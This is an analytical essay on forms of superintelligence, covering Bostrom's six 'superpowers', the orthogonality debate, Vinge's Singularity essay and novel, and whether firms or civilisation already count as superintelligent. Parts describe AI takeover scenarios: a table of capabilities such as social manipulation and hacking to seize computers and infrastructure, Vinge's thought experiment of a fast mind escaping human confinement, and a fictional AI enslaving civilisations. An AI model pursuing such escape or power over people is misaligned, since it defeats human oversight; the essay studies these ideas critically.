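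Bostrom concluded that new ideas and technologies would appear "at a furious pace". A commenter in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* disagreed. Athens in the fourth century BC probably had only a few hundred intellectuals, yet one of them was Aristotle. Today there may be a thousand or ten thousand times as many trained composers as in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but we don't recognise a thousand of them as Mozart's equals. Using four lists of significant advances, the commenter calculated that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so total output would have stayed roughly constant. He blamed organisation, because a field has limited attention and can't absorb most of what its members produce.

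These figures are unpublished, and lists are a poor measure of the total, because a list of the hundred greatest advances has a hundred entries no matter how many advances people made. Athens is also a biased example, since people remember it partly because Aristotle lived there. One respondent asked whether science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. The claim implies that it would, which is very hard to believe.

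Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist in the discussion gave the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. For the first paper, which led to a Nobel Prize, researchers made some graphene, attached a few wires and measured it at low temperature. Some years later, his group's clearest route to a publishable result was to stack two large, flawless sheets with a layer of boron nitride between them, attach wires at exact positions and then destroy the surface underneath, all without leaving a wrinkle. If this is typical, MegaEarth would use up the easy discoveries quickly and then slow down, although by then it would be far ahead of us.

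The disagreement is about how fast discovery grows with population. If the rate of discovery is proportional to population raised to some power *λ*, MegaEarth's rate would be 10^(6*λ*) times ours. That is a million times ours if *λ* is 1. If *λ* is 0.5, it is a thousand times, which is probably still enough for a collective superintelligence, but at 0.1 it is only about four times. The commenter's figures imply a *λ* near zero. MegaEarth therefore makes a good case only if the returns to extra people are not extremely poor, and the thought experiment doesn't establish whether they are.

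### From many minds to one

MegaEarth's people could also become more integrated by communicating better and finding ways for many of them to work on the same hard problem. Bostrom thought that with enough integration, a collective might become a single large mind, and so a quality superintelligence. He meant it would function as one intellect, and left open whether it would be conscious.

He did not say how much integration this would take, and his example of ants suggests that good organisation is not enough. But machines have better prospects than people. A billion copies of a program could merge their databases every hour, so that each knew what any of them had learned. (The first brain emulations probably couldn't do this, because different brains don't store memories in a common format.) Copies with the same goal could also avoid most of the disputes that slow human groups down.

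Size is also less of an obstacle for machines. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, so a brain can't be wider than about 60 centimetres if a signal is to cross it and return within ten milliseconds. An electronic system with the same time limit could be about a thousand kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet. A very large machine could therefore act as one unit, but this doesn't show that it would have the new kinds of thoughts a quality superintelligence needs, rather than the old kinds with less delay.

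### Indirect reach

Bostrom defines a system's *direct reach* as the tasks it can do with its current abilities. Its *indirect reach* also includes what it could do after developing new abilities or building other systems. He argued that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach. Present-day humanity shares that indirect reach if it can eventually build some form of superintelligence, though a superintelligence would gain the necessary abilities sooner.

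This is in slight tension with another of his claims, that a quality superintelligence might solve some problems that no loosely integrated collective could solve, however large. If designing a quality superintelligence were one of those problems, such a collective could never design one. Bostrom allows for a collective that first amplifies its own intelligence, but that assumes it can. Evolution is some evidence that it can, since blind trial and error turned ape brains into human ones, and a huge collective could run a similar search much faster. Assuming that such a search could go beyond the human level is an extrapolation, though not an extreme one.

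Time matters much less to a system without rivals. Bostrom thought that humanity, starting from its present abilities, could eventually settle much of the accessible universe if it were united and patient, took the risks to its survival seriously, and met no intelligent opposition. A system with rivals may lose before it acquires the abilities it lacks, so in chapter 6 he measures a system's abilities against those of everyone else.

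### The six superpowers

| Superpower | Skills | Possible uses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals, defeating intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Winning human support, influencing governments |
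| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Taking over computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing and modelling new technologies | Building weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft |
| Economic productivity | Many kinds of productive intellectual work | Earning money to buy influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom listed tasks because he thought a general score would be uninformative. If someone established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do.

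A system has one of these superpowers if it "sufficiently excels" at the task, and the threshold depends on the task. For strategising, social manipulation and hacking, the system must be highly skilled compared with its rivals, its targets or the experts defending against it. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, its capabilities must substantially exceed those of the rest of global civilisation combined. *Superintelligence 8*, the same reading group's guide to chapter 6, summarises the chapter as if the combined standard applied to all six, but the book uses it only for the last three.

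Bostrom concludes that only one agent at a time can have a particular superpower. Under the combined standard, this follows from arithmetic if capabilities can be added. Let *a* and *b* be the capabilities of two agents and *r* that of everyone else. Both agents have the superpower only if *a* > *b* + *r* and *b* > *a* + *r*. Adding these inequalities gives 0 > 2*r*, which is impossible. The argument is weaker for hacking, where two equally good AIs might both be far better than any human defender. In a note, Bostrom allows a looser usage for such cases, which leaves the other AI out of the comparison.

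A full-blown superintelligence would have all six superpowers, but other systems might have only some. Bostrom could imagine a very large collective of human-like minds that had the economic productivity superpower but not the strategising one. An engineering AI might excel only at technology research, although he suspected that it would need broad knowledge to interpret requests, obtain materials and deal with malfunctions.

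### Superpowers and humanity's output

An AI can produce as much as all of humanity and still lack the economic productivity superpower, which requires it to produce substantially more than the rest of civilisation, including other AIs. Suppose that four AIs each produce as much as all people together. Each accounts for only a fifth of total output, so none has the superpower. A single AI that exactly equalled everyone else's output would produce half the total and would also fall short.

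A superpower is a capability, so a system can have one without producing anything. An AI on an isolated computer might be capable of out-earning the world and still earn nothing. In practice, its output would depend on how many computers, robots and customers it could get. Bostrom thought one willing human helper might be enough to start with, but acknowledged that a lack of laboratory equipment could hold back a superintelligence's research.

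High earnings in one field would not be enough either. Bostrom pointed out that if an AI earned its owners several billion dollars a year, that income would still be about ten thousand times smaller than the rest of the world economy. To rival that economy, the AI would have to be good at many kinds of work.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, questioned whether more intelligence brings more power. Bostrom argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other species. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but not much more control over the world. This objection weakens the inference that a very intelligent system would acquire superpowers, though it doesn't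 affect the definition of a superpower, which already requires success at the task.

### The criticism that "intelligence" changes its meaning

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) argues that Bostrom uses three conceptions of intelligence: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a single quantity that can rise or fall, and, in chapter 7, skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. According to the critique, the cognitive superpowers need the first conception, because planning skill alone would not provide fluent language or the ability to manipulate people. Rapid self-improvement needs the second. The third supports Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The critique concludes that no single conception makes all these claims plausible.

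Müller and Cannon (2021) made a similar argument about the danger from AI in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The claim that people would lose control of a superintelligence, they argued, is about general intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. They reasoned that a machine that surpassed people in every domain would also surpass them at ethics, so it could presumably see that turning the world into paperclips was wrong and choose another goal.

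The best reply is Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argued that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims, since he could hardly think of any kind of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can understand ethics and still judge each action by how many paperclips it leads to. Giving up its goal usually leads to fewer, so it keeps the goal. It would change its goal if, for example, a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it agreed to value ecosystems instead. On this view, the machine can reflect on its goals and revise them, but rarely has a reason to. Häggström left open whether there are objective moral truths that could change a machine's goals once it understood them.

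The same reasoning applies to the superpowers. A system that is excellent at planning and prediction in general should be able to predict how people will respond to what it tells them, and if its plan requires a skill it lacks, it has a reason to acquire that skill. This indirect reach makes the superpowers plausible for a good enough planner but doesn't guarantee them, because the system still needs time and a way to learn.

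The criticism of rapid self-improvement is more serious. If intelligence is a single quantity *I*, and a system improves in proportion to its present level, then

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, so *I* grows exponentially.

The critique objects that there may be no such quantity, only many separate abilities. A commenter under the critique answered that an AI could improve several abilities at once, and the mathematics supports this. Suppose that skill at programming, *x*, improves at a rate *ky*, where *y* is skill at designing experiments, and that *y* improves at a rate *kx*. Their sum then obeys

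d(*x* + *y*)/d*t* = *k*(*x* + *y*)

and grows exponentially, although neither skill is "intelligence". The abilities do have to keep improving one another, however. If an essential one stops responding, or each gain makes the next one harder, growth could slow down a great deal. Bostrom's argument for rapid self-improvement doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, but it does need this mutual support, and the word "intelligence" makes that easy to take for granted.

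## Vinge's Powers and strong superhumanity

Bostrom's threshold for a collective superintelligence depends on how much better it performs than existing systems. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, was more interested in minds that humans could not match with any amount of extra speed or extra people. He argued in a 1993 essay that such minds were coming, and had already imagined them in his 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

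### Four routes

Vinge presented the essay at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence in one or more of four ways:

- A computer might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network might wake up together with its users.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhumanly intelligent.
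- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The second and third routes are forms of what Vinge called *intelligence amplification*. He thought they were probably much easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. He reckoned that even in 1993, someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and office networks that would make a team more effective than its individual members. Designers of such networks could treat the group as a "combination organism" and give it something like rules of order, so that the project used members' expertise but kept their egos out.

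Vinge called the arrival of superhuman minds the *Singularity*. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By that standard, machines could multiply the world's economic output a hundredfold without causing a Singularity, as long as none was more intelligent than a person.

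Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. Hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further improvements needed. People would have some very powerful computers, but none would ever wake up. He thought this period would look like a golden age and also be the end of progress.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with limited access to outside data, and your captors think a million times more slowly than you do. Given a few years of your own time, you would surely find a way out. A year for you would be about 32 seconds for them, so if your plan took five years, they would have less than three minutes to notice it.

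Vinge called this kind of fast, human-like mind *weakly superhuman*. He expected it to burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but each of those weeks would feel to it like 19,000 years.

Vinge used *strong superhumanity* to mean intelligence that surpasses the human mind in more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after "a thousand years of doggy living". At a million times normal speed, those years would take about nine hours, and the dog would presumably still be unable to follow a simple proof. Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, which is only faster, and that people would make better guesses about the future by thinking about the strong kind.

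Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like. He expected such minds to exchange information much faster than speech or writing allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. Their self-awareness could then grow or shrink to suit the problem. A strongly superhuman mind would probably contain many smaller agents, some of them as capable as people. But these points mostly describe how a mind is organised, and Vinge didn't explain how they would produce insights that humans can't have. Bostrom later suggested that a well-integrated collective might become a quality superintelligence, which leaves much the same thing unexplained.

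### The opaque wall

Vinge had two reasons to doubt that people could predict what would follow. One was speed. Most animals adapt only as fast as natural selection, which works by trial and error in the real world. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still might bring about in the next century what people had expected to take a million years.

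Speed alone would make forecasting harder, but not necessarily impossible. A historian can understand a revolution that lasted a week, and a weakly superhuman mind would have human motives and ideas, however quickly it acted on them.

The other reason was the difference in kind. Vinge said he could describe the weeks after the Singularity only by analogy, and he compared them to the rise of humankind. He thought Good's ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, just as people are not the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

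These two reasons are in some tension. The comparison with natural selection is about speed, but the dog example is meant to show that speed is not enough. The reasons are consistent if people first gained a new ability, imagining consequences, and this ability then made them faster. But a machine that only runs the same simulations more quickly gains speed without a new ability.

According to Vinge, writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out realistically what technology might do, were perhaps the first to feel the effect. They met "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. By 1993, even empires within the solar system seemed to belong to a posthuman age, as galactic empires once had.

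This is weak evidence for the unknowability claim, which holds that people could not understand or predict minds greatly superior to their own. A novelist needs characters whose motives readers can follow, so a future could become impossible to write about long before it became impossible to forecast. Vinge himself made several predictions about life beyond the wall. He expected very fast networks and human-level machines employed as components of larger minds, and he thought human extinction was possible. The claim is therefore more plausible for a superhuman mind's particular plans than for its general circumstances, though the essay does not make this distinction.

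### The Zones of Thought

In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge (1992) got around the difficulty of depicting a future with superhuman intelligence by changing the laws of physics. The galaxy has four regions, called the Zones of Thought, and the further a region is from the centre, the more intelligence it allows.

| Zone | Location | What is possible there |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | The galaxy's core | Almost no intelligence |
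| Slow Zone | Around the core, including Earth | Human-level minds and limited AI, but no travel faster than light |
| Beyond | Further out | Conscious AI and travel faster than light |
| Transcend | The outermost region and the space between galaxies | Godlike minds |

Walton (2011), in *A Finite Future*, explains the Zones as Vinge's way to keep telling human stories. He believed that a Singularity would end human adventures in spaceships, so he needed a universe where a Singularity was impossible in most places. Walton, herself a science fiction writer, thinks the Singularity is "completely kooky" but admires what Vinge built to avoid it. Clute (2020), in an introduction to the novel, traces the idea partly to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system leaves a region of space that had been dulling everyone's mind.

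Vinge devised the Zones before he wrote the essay. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, he recalled that he had worked out most of this universe before he wrote "The Blabber", a novella set in it, over the Christmas break of 1987–88.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* describes AIs in the Beyond as reaching superhuman levels, whereas Walton describes them as equivalent to humans. The novel is closer to Walton's account, since its heroine, the librarian Ravna, knows that anyone who wants to build a truly superhuman mind has to go to the Transcend.

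### How Powers arise and how long they last

The godlike minds of the Transcend are called *Powers*. Some were once civilisations, and Clute notes that whole civilisations in the upper Beyond tend to transcend and then disappear from the stories of those below. Others begin as machines built in the Transcend, often from instructions in an ancient archive. No one can test these instructions properly anywhere else, and they may become conscious once they are running.

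The novel opens with an accident of this sort. Researchers from a human civilisation find an archive lost for perhaps five billion years, and they follow its recipes to build a local computer network. The network becomes a Power almost without their noticing. When it is "barely three days old", it is already greater than anything humans could imagine. Later, it changes more in ten seconds than a human civilisation does in ten thousand years, a rate about thirty billion times as fast. It then enslaves or destroys many civilisations of the Beyond, whose people call it the Blight.

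Most Powers take little interest in anyone below them, and few stay in touch for more than five or ten years. They may get bored, turn into something else or die. One that has kept talking for eleven years is nicknamed "Old One". Ravna's favourite explanation, which is close to the essay's, is that animals change at the pace of evolution, human-level species reach the limits of their Zone within a few thousand years, and Powers change so fast that none remains the same for long.

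The people of the Beyond study Powers in a discipline called Applied Theology. They sort them into types and classes, keep records of earlier disasters, and work out how to trade with the Transcend without being destroyed, which makes up about a third of the subject. To explain what a Power is like, they resort to comparisons with animals. Ravna asks how long a fish would have to study to understand human motivation, and says the comparison isn't a good one but is the only safe one.

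Applied Theology can be useful without explaining what Powers want. Old One's trading partners correctly infer from its type that it is unlikely to be malicious. But experts also classify the Blight as a well-known kind of danger, and they are badly wrong. Old One makes the same mistake, so being a Power is evidently not enough to understand another Power. It doesn't take the Blight seriously and dies when the Blight attacks it.

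The Strange Horizons review describes the Powers' concerns as "mostly incomprehensible to lesser minds". The word "mostly" is accurate, because anyone can understand the Blight's desire to survive, spread and get rid of its enemies. The narrator translates its feelings into human ones such as horror and relief, after warning that they are both more and less than what a person would feel. In a working note, Vinge wrote that he really didn't want to tell part of the story from the Blight's point of view, but had to.

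The annotated edition includes many such notes, which Vinge warned were often cryptic and inconsistent. When a reader of the draft asked him to define a Power, he pointed to two scenes instead. According to another note, Powers may seem fickle only because people have such a small interface with them. Seeing too little of a Power is a different problem from having too limited a mind to understand it. Someone who saw only one word in a thousand of a person's letters would also find the writer unpredictable, but could fix that by reading more.

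### Different in kind

In the novel, no number of civilisations can equal a Power, however long they work, so the difference between them must be more than speed or output. The Known Net, the communications network of the Beyond, links hundreds of millions of worlds and has existed in some form for billions of years, but its members still can't build a superhuman mind where they live. They also can't make the antigravity fabric that holds up their grandest buildings, and have to import it from the edge of the Transcend. By contrast, a network that is three days old and has never sold anything is already becoming a Power.

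Old One doesn't look especially large if one counts only its business with the Beyond. Early in the novel, on its busiest day so far, it uses nearly 5% of the capacity of Relay, a communications hub that handles about 2% of the Known Net's traffic, so its share of the whole is roughly a thousandth. Old One can outbid any other customer in Relay's part of the Beyond, but even when it seizes most of Relay during the Blight's attack, it controls no more than about 2% of the Net's traffic. These figures leave out whatever Old One does in the Transcend, which nobody at Relay can measure.

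A Power therefore doesn't have to meet a whole-humanity standard based on total output. It also doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined, as Bostrom's economic superpower must be, and many Powers coexist. Conversely, a billion fast, human-like machines could produce more than humanity and still not be a Power.

The novel isn't evidence that real minds differ in this way, because Vinge invented the laws of physics that prevent anyone in the Beyond from building a superhuman mind. Even a Power loses its abilities in the wrong surroundings. When the Blight invades a fleeing ship's simple computers, the agents it sends are less intelligent than a person.

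### From the novel to real forecasts

Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits, were among the novel's keenest readers. On the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, members argued about whether the novel's plot was consistent with "The Blabber". The Low Golden Willow (1997), in *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, thought the novella was only a prototype and that nobody should try to reconcile the two.

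Some of them also used Vinge's vocabulary to describe the real future. In essays from the late 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky called the superintelligences he expected "Powers", and he named his website The Low Beyond, after the part of Vinge's galaxy nearest the Slow Zone.

Calling a future machine a Power is vivid, but it suggests, without argument, that the machine will be a single entity, different in kind from people and beyond their understanding. It also leaves out the Zones, which protect the novel's lesser species by making it hard for Powers to reach them. Ravna thinks that without the Zones, human-level intelligence would probably not exist. Real machines would have no such barrier between them and people.

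### What the dog argument proves

The dog argument is convincing about dogs. Its general point can be put in terms of probability. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a chance *p* of success and that a mind makes *N* independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If an attempt's chance of success, *p*, is zero, then no number of attempts, *N*, will solve the problem. A faster mind therefore gains nothing from its extra attempts if it lacks an ability the problem requires. If *p* is small but not zero, speed can make an enormous difference. With a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, a million attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and ten million almost always produce one.

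For a dog trying to prove a theorem, *p* is presumably zero, because the dog can't state the theorem or recognise a proof. The argument doesn't show that *p* is zero for people on any problem. A long series of failures is poor evidence of that, since it looks much the same whether success is impossible or just very unlikely.

People also differ from dogs in being able to raise *p*. A dog that lived for a thousand years would accumulate little except memories. In the same time, people would write things down, teach one another and invent new notation and instruments. Nobody 12,000 years ago could have solved a differential equation, but students now do so with much the same brains. An inability that looks permanent may only mean that no one has yet invented the right tool. In a related reply to Vinge in 1998, Robin Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher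 levels at least in general terms.

A dog doesn't know that it can't do algebra, so our failure to notice a gap in our own abilities tells us very little. Every other species we know of lacks some important mental ability, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were the first to lack none. This is a reason to take Vinge's idea of strong superhumanity seriously, but it is far from proof. Language and writing may have been the last abilities a species needed to work out everything else, in which case some species had to be the first to have them all.

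Whether such a gap exists matters a great deal when comparing a machine with all of humanity. If each person has a small chance of solving a problem, eight billion people are much more likely to solve it than one. But if the problem requires an ability that the human brain lacks, and people can't build a substitute, adding more people doesn't help.

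## The view that civilisation is already a superintelligence

Vinge assumes in his dog argument that people have never dealt with a mind greater than their own. Some of his readers disagreed. Firms, markets and science already do things that no individual can, so in their view people have lived inside superhuman intelligences for centuries. Damien Sullivan made this case on the Extropians' mailing list in September 1998, during a debate about Vinge's essay.

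Sullivan started from the Zones, where civilisations in the upper Beyond sell goods that their neighbours lower down can't make, even when the neighbours understand the designs. The makers are not much cleverer as individuals, but conditions in their region let them link more people and computers. Sullivan thought rich countries had a similar advantage over poor ones, because literacy, reliable contracts and working prices let strangers form very large organisations.

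Sullivan compared the market economy to an ocean of minds in which organisations form and dissolve. One formed to fight the Second World War and another to reach the Moon, and afterwards the companies and factories turned to other work. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. In his view, a chief executive has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions based on "superhuman levels of prior processing". He concluded that the Singularity had already happened, or was still going on, and that language, writing, money and law had produced it.

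His comparison with the novel doesn't extend to the Powers, however. The best-organised civilisation in the Beyond can't build a Power, so organisation alone doesn't cover everything Vinge had in mind.

### Things nobody understands

A 747 has about six million parts, and for each of them somebody knows what it does. Nobody knows them all. Strong superhumanity would require something different, a part that no human could understand after any amount of study. If *U(i, k)* means that person *i* can understand part *k*, the two cases are:

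- Airliner: for every *k* there is some *i* with *U(i, k)*, but no single *i* has *U(i, k)* for every *k*.
- Strongly superhuman design: there is some *k* for which no *i* has *U(i, k)*.

Sullivan's examples are all of the first kind.

Markets are a better example than aircraft because nobody has to plan the result. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin. If a mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it. The market as a whole responds sensibly, though almost none of its members know about the closure. The essay *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) treats markets, bureaucracy and democracy as much larger relatives of today's language models, each with a "quite literally incomprehensible" mass of human knowledge and beliefs behind it.

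In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give the older example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the wider economy. They conclude that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent" than the scribe. The scribe's ignorance alone doesn't establish this. A farmer may not know that grazing a hillside will wash away the soil, but that doesn't make the hillside intelligent. Better evidence is that the accounts solved a problem, by letting officials store and share out more grain than anyone could have tracked from memory.

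### Intelligence outside the brain

Vinge took the idea seriously. Gregory Stock's book *Metaman* (1993) describes people and their machines merging into a global organism, and Vinge wrote in 1998 that this had come to seem a much more plausible route to the Singularity, and probably a very gentle one. He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought it had happened centuries ago. But he considered two other outcomes more likely: a very fast takeoff through finely distributed computing, and no Singularity at all.

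He also thought that firms might be a better model for superhuman minds than animals are. When a firm fails, its knowledge can survive in other firms, and a firm can merge, split or change size in ways that an animal can't.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation. In a summary that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet wrote that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves", and that this system has been improving itself for a long time. He also thought that the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence. He asked readers to imagine a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus on the sea floor, where it might not survive more than a few days.

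In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he objected that forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on an unstated definition of intelligence. They treat intelligence as a property of the brain alone, so that a system needs only a better brain to become more intelligent.

Chollet is right that a person raised without language or tools would achieve very little. But a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't become an engineer either, so the brain must matter as well. Suppose, very crudely, that what people achieve is

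*A* = *b* × *c*

where *b* is the quality of their brains and *c* is everything they inherit from civilisation. Nearly all the growth in *A* since the Stone Age has come from *c*, because brains have hardly changed. This fits Chollet's account of history, but it can't tell us what would happen if *b* increased too, and that is what the people he was criticising expect machines to do.

### Organisations with views of their own

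An organisation might produce more than any individual without being a mind. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents, with beliefs and aims that differ from their members'. Their standard example is a court of three judges, in which the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
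|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it contradicts itself. List and Pettit proved that this can happen under any voting rule that treats all judges alike and all questions alike. The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two questions and deducing the answer to the third. It will then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. To be consistent, a group therefore sometimes has to hold a view that most of its members reject.

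This is a good argument that groups can be agents, but it applies even to a group of three people, so it doesn't show that group agents are especially intelligent. Markets, science and humanity as a whole probably fail the test altogether, because they have no procedure for reaching a joint view and acting on it. A firm is much more like a mind than the world economy is, even though the world economy produces far more.

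In a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl described corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences, with abilities that people lack on their own. His example was Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, and the workers became better at improving their own steps without anyone having to understand everything about the car.

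Weyl cares whether a system monitors itself and responds to new information by its own logic, more than whether it performs tasks as a human would. He compared superintelligence to Gaia, the hypothesis that life and its surroundings form one self-regulating system. But this test is loose, since a system can keep its temperature steady for millions of years without being able to solve a new problem. Kaizen is stronger evidence, since the same workers started finding improvements they had previously missed.

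### A second civilisation

If humanity's abilities belong to a system of many people, tools and institutions, then a machine that matched all of humanity would presumably be a similar system, with specialists, shared records and ways to settle disagreements. On this view it would be a second civilisation, perhaps a faster and cheaper one, rather than a new kind of thing.

Sullivan expected direct links between minds to transform individual lives but to change organisations less. Training would cost less, and members might be more honest because they would be less self-interested, but they would still cooperate much as people in firms do now. He admitted that if people dissolved into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", this would count as a Singularity for a novelist, even if an economist saw only a modest rise in output.

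Evans and colleagues apply the idea to current AI. They expect the next large growth in intelligence to resemble the growth of a city, and to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They consider the older picture of one machine improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". Efforts to prevent such a machine may therefore target something that will never exist, and they would prefer more work on institutions in which people and AI systems check one another.

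One of their arguments is that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Their examples are primate groups, language, and then writing, law and bureaucracy. Primate groups are a poor example, because the cited research, by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, links larger groups to a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Social life may have caused the improvement, but the improvement was still in individual brains.

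Their other argument comes from experiments on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. While working on hard problems, the models wrote out something like a debate, with questions and corrections from different perspectives, though nobody had trained them to do this. Accuracy improved when the researchers encouraged the conversational style, which suggests that the debate helped. This is evidence about how to reason well, but it doesn't favour many minds over one. If a debate inside one model makes it a society, then a person who argues with themselves is a society too, and so would be the single giant machine that Evans and colleagues think unlikely.

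The comparison with firms has also led people to opposite conclusions about danger. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* equates the feared machine with the modern company. Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, argued in 2017 that fears of a ruthless superintelligence really described unchecked capitalism. Alexander (2018) replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* that fusion power plants would resemble stars, yet nobody takes this as proof that such plants are impossible. A commenter thought Alexander had misread Chiang, who was writing about capitalism and didn't need to show that AI was safe. Even so, a resemblance between firms and superintelligent machines is no reason to think the machines won't be built or won't be dangerous.

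### What a firm can't do

Bostrom excluded present civilisation from his category by definition, but other critics of the comparison point to specific abilities that organisations lack. Alexander argued in 2015 that groups of people are not superintelligences. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the fullest list of differences. It grants that firms are strongly superhuman at work that can be divided among many people, but on other work they are about as good as a capable person. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have hired a very strong Go player, but it would not have played much better than that player, and so would have lost to the world champion.

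Speed is another difference. Robert Miles, in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, distinguishes throughput, how much work a system finishes in a given time, from latency, how long it takes to deal with any one thing. A disk sent by post can carry a lot of data, but it takes days to arrive. Firms have high throughput but usually react more slowly than a single person. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control them. A machine could have high throughput and also react quickly.

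Firms also make mistakes that outsiders can see. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* noted that a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive, because investors had known for years that something was wrong. By contrast, an amateur who sees a modern chess program make a seemingly bad move should assume that the move is good. The commenter concluded that firms are not superintelligences. This argument sets a very high standard, since a machine could be far better than people at most things and still make an occasional visible mistake. It also applies less well to markets, because very few people can reliably predict short-term changes in large companies' share prices.

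Machines could rebuild their own minds, which is probably the most important difference for the idea of a second civilisation. Human civilisation does improve itself, as Chollet says, but only through better tools, schools and institutions. A civilisation of machines could give one member a much larger brain, whereas a firm can only hire more people and have them talk to each other.

### An airliner and a proof

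Joe Sutter's team at Boeing, which designed the 747, had about 4,500 people. One engineer would have needed 4,500 years to work as many hours as the team did in one year. The team's joint result, *H(a)*, is far above the best individual's, max *hᵢ(a)*, and Boeing is superhuman by any reasonable standard. But it would not necessarily beat a fast machine. A human-like mind running a million times faster would do 4,500 years of thinking in under two days, although it would still have to wait for wind tunnel tests.

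Finding a single mathematical insight is different, because half of an insight is often no use. Miles offers a simple model for such problems. Each person suggests one idea, whose quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the group keeps the best. For *n* independent suggestions, the expected quality of the best is at most

100 + 20 √(2 ln *n*)

which grows extremely slowly. The exact averages are about 111 for two people, 150 for a hundred and 165 for a thousand. (Miles gives 107, 125 and 135, which fit a standard deviation about half as large.) All eight billion people would reach only about 228. Going from a thousand people to the whole world multiplies the group by eight million and roughly doubles its advantage over one person.

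Real groups could do worse, because people tend to have similar ideas and may not recognise the best one. They could also do much better if exceptionally good ideas are more common than a bell curve predicts, as may well be true in mathematics. The best idea is also easier to recognise in mathematics, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding it. In either case, the idea the group chooses is one that a person had, so for an indivisible problem *H(a)* is about equal to max *hᵢ(a)* and no longer "far exceeds" it.

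Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem offers evidence for both sides. Wiles worked on it for about seven years, mostly alone and in secret, and in 1993 announced a proof that turned out to have a gap. In September 1994 he suddenly saw that the reason one of his methods had failed was exactly what he needed to make an abandoned one work. It's hard to see how a committee could have had that thought if different members had known the two methods.

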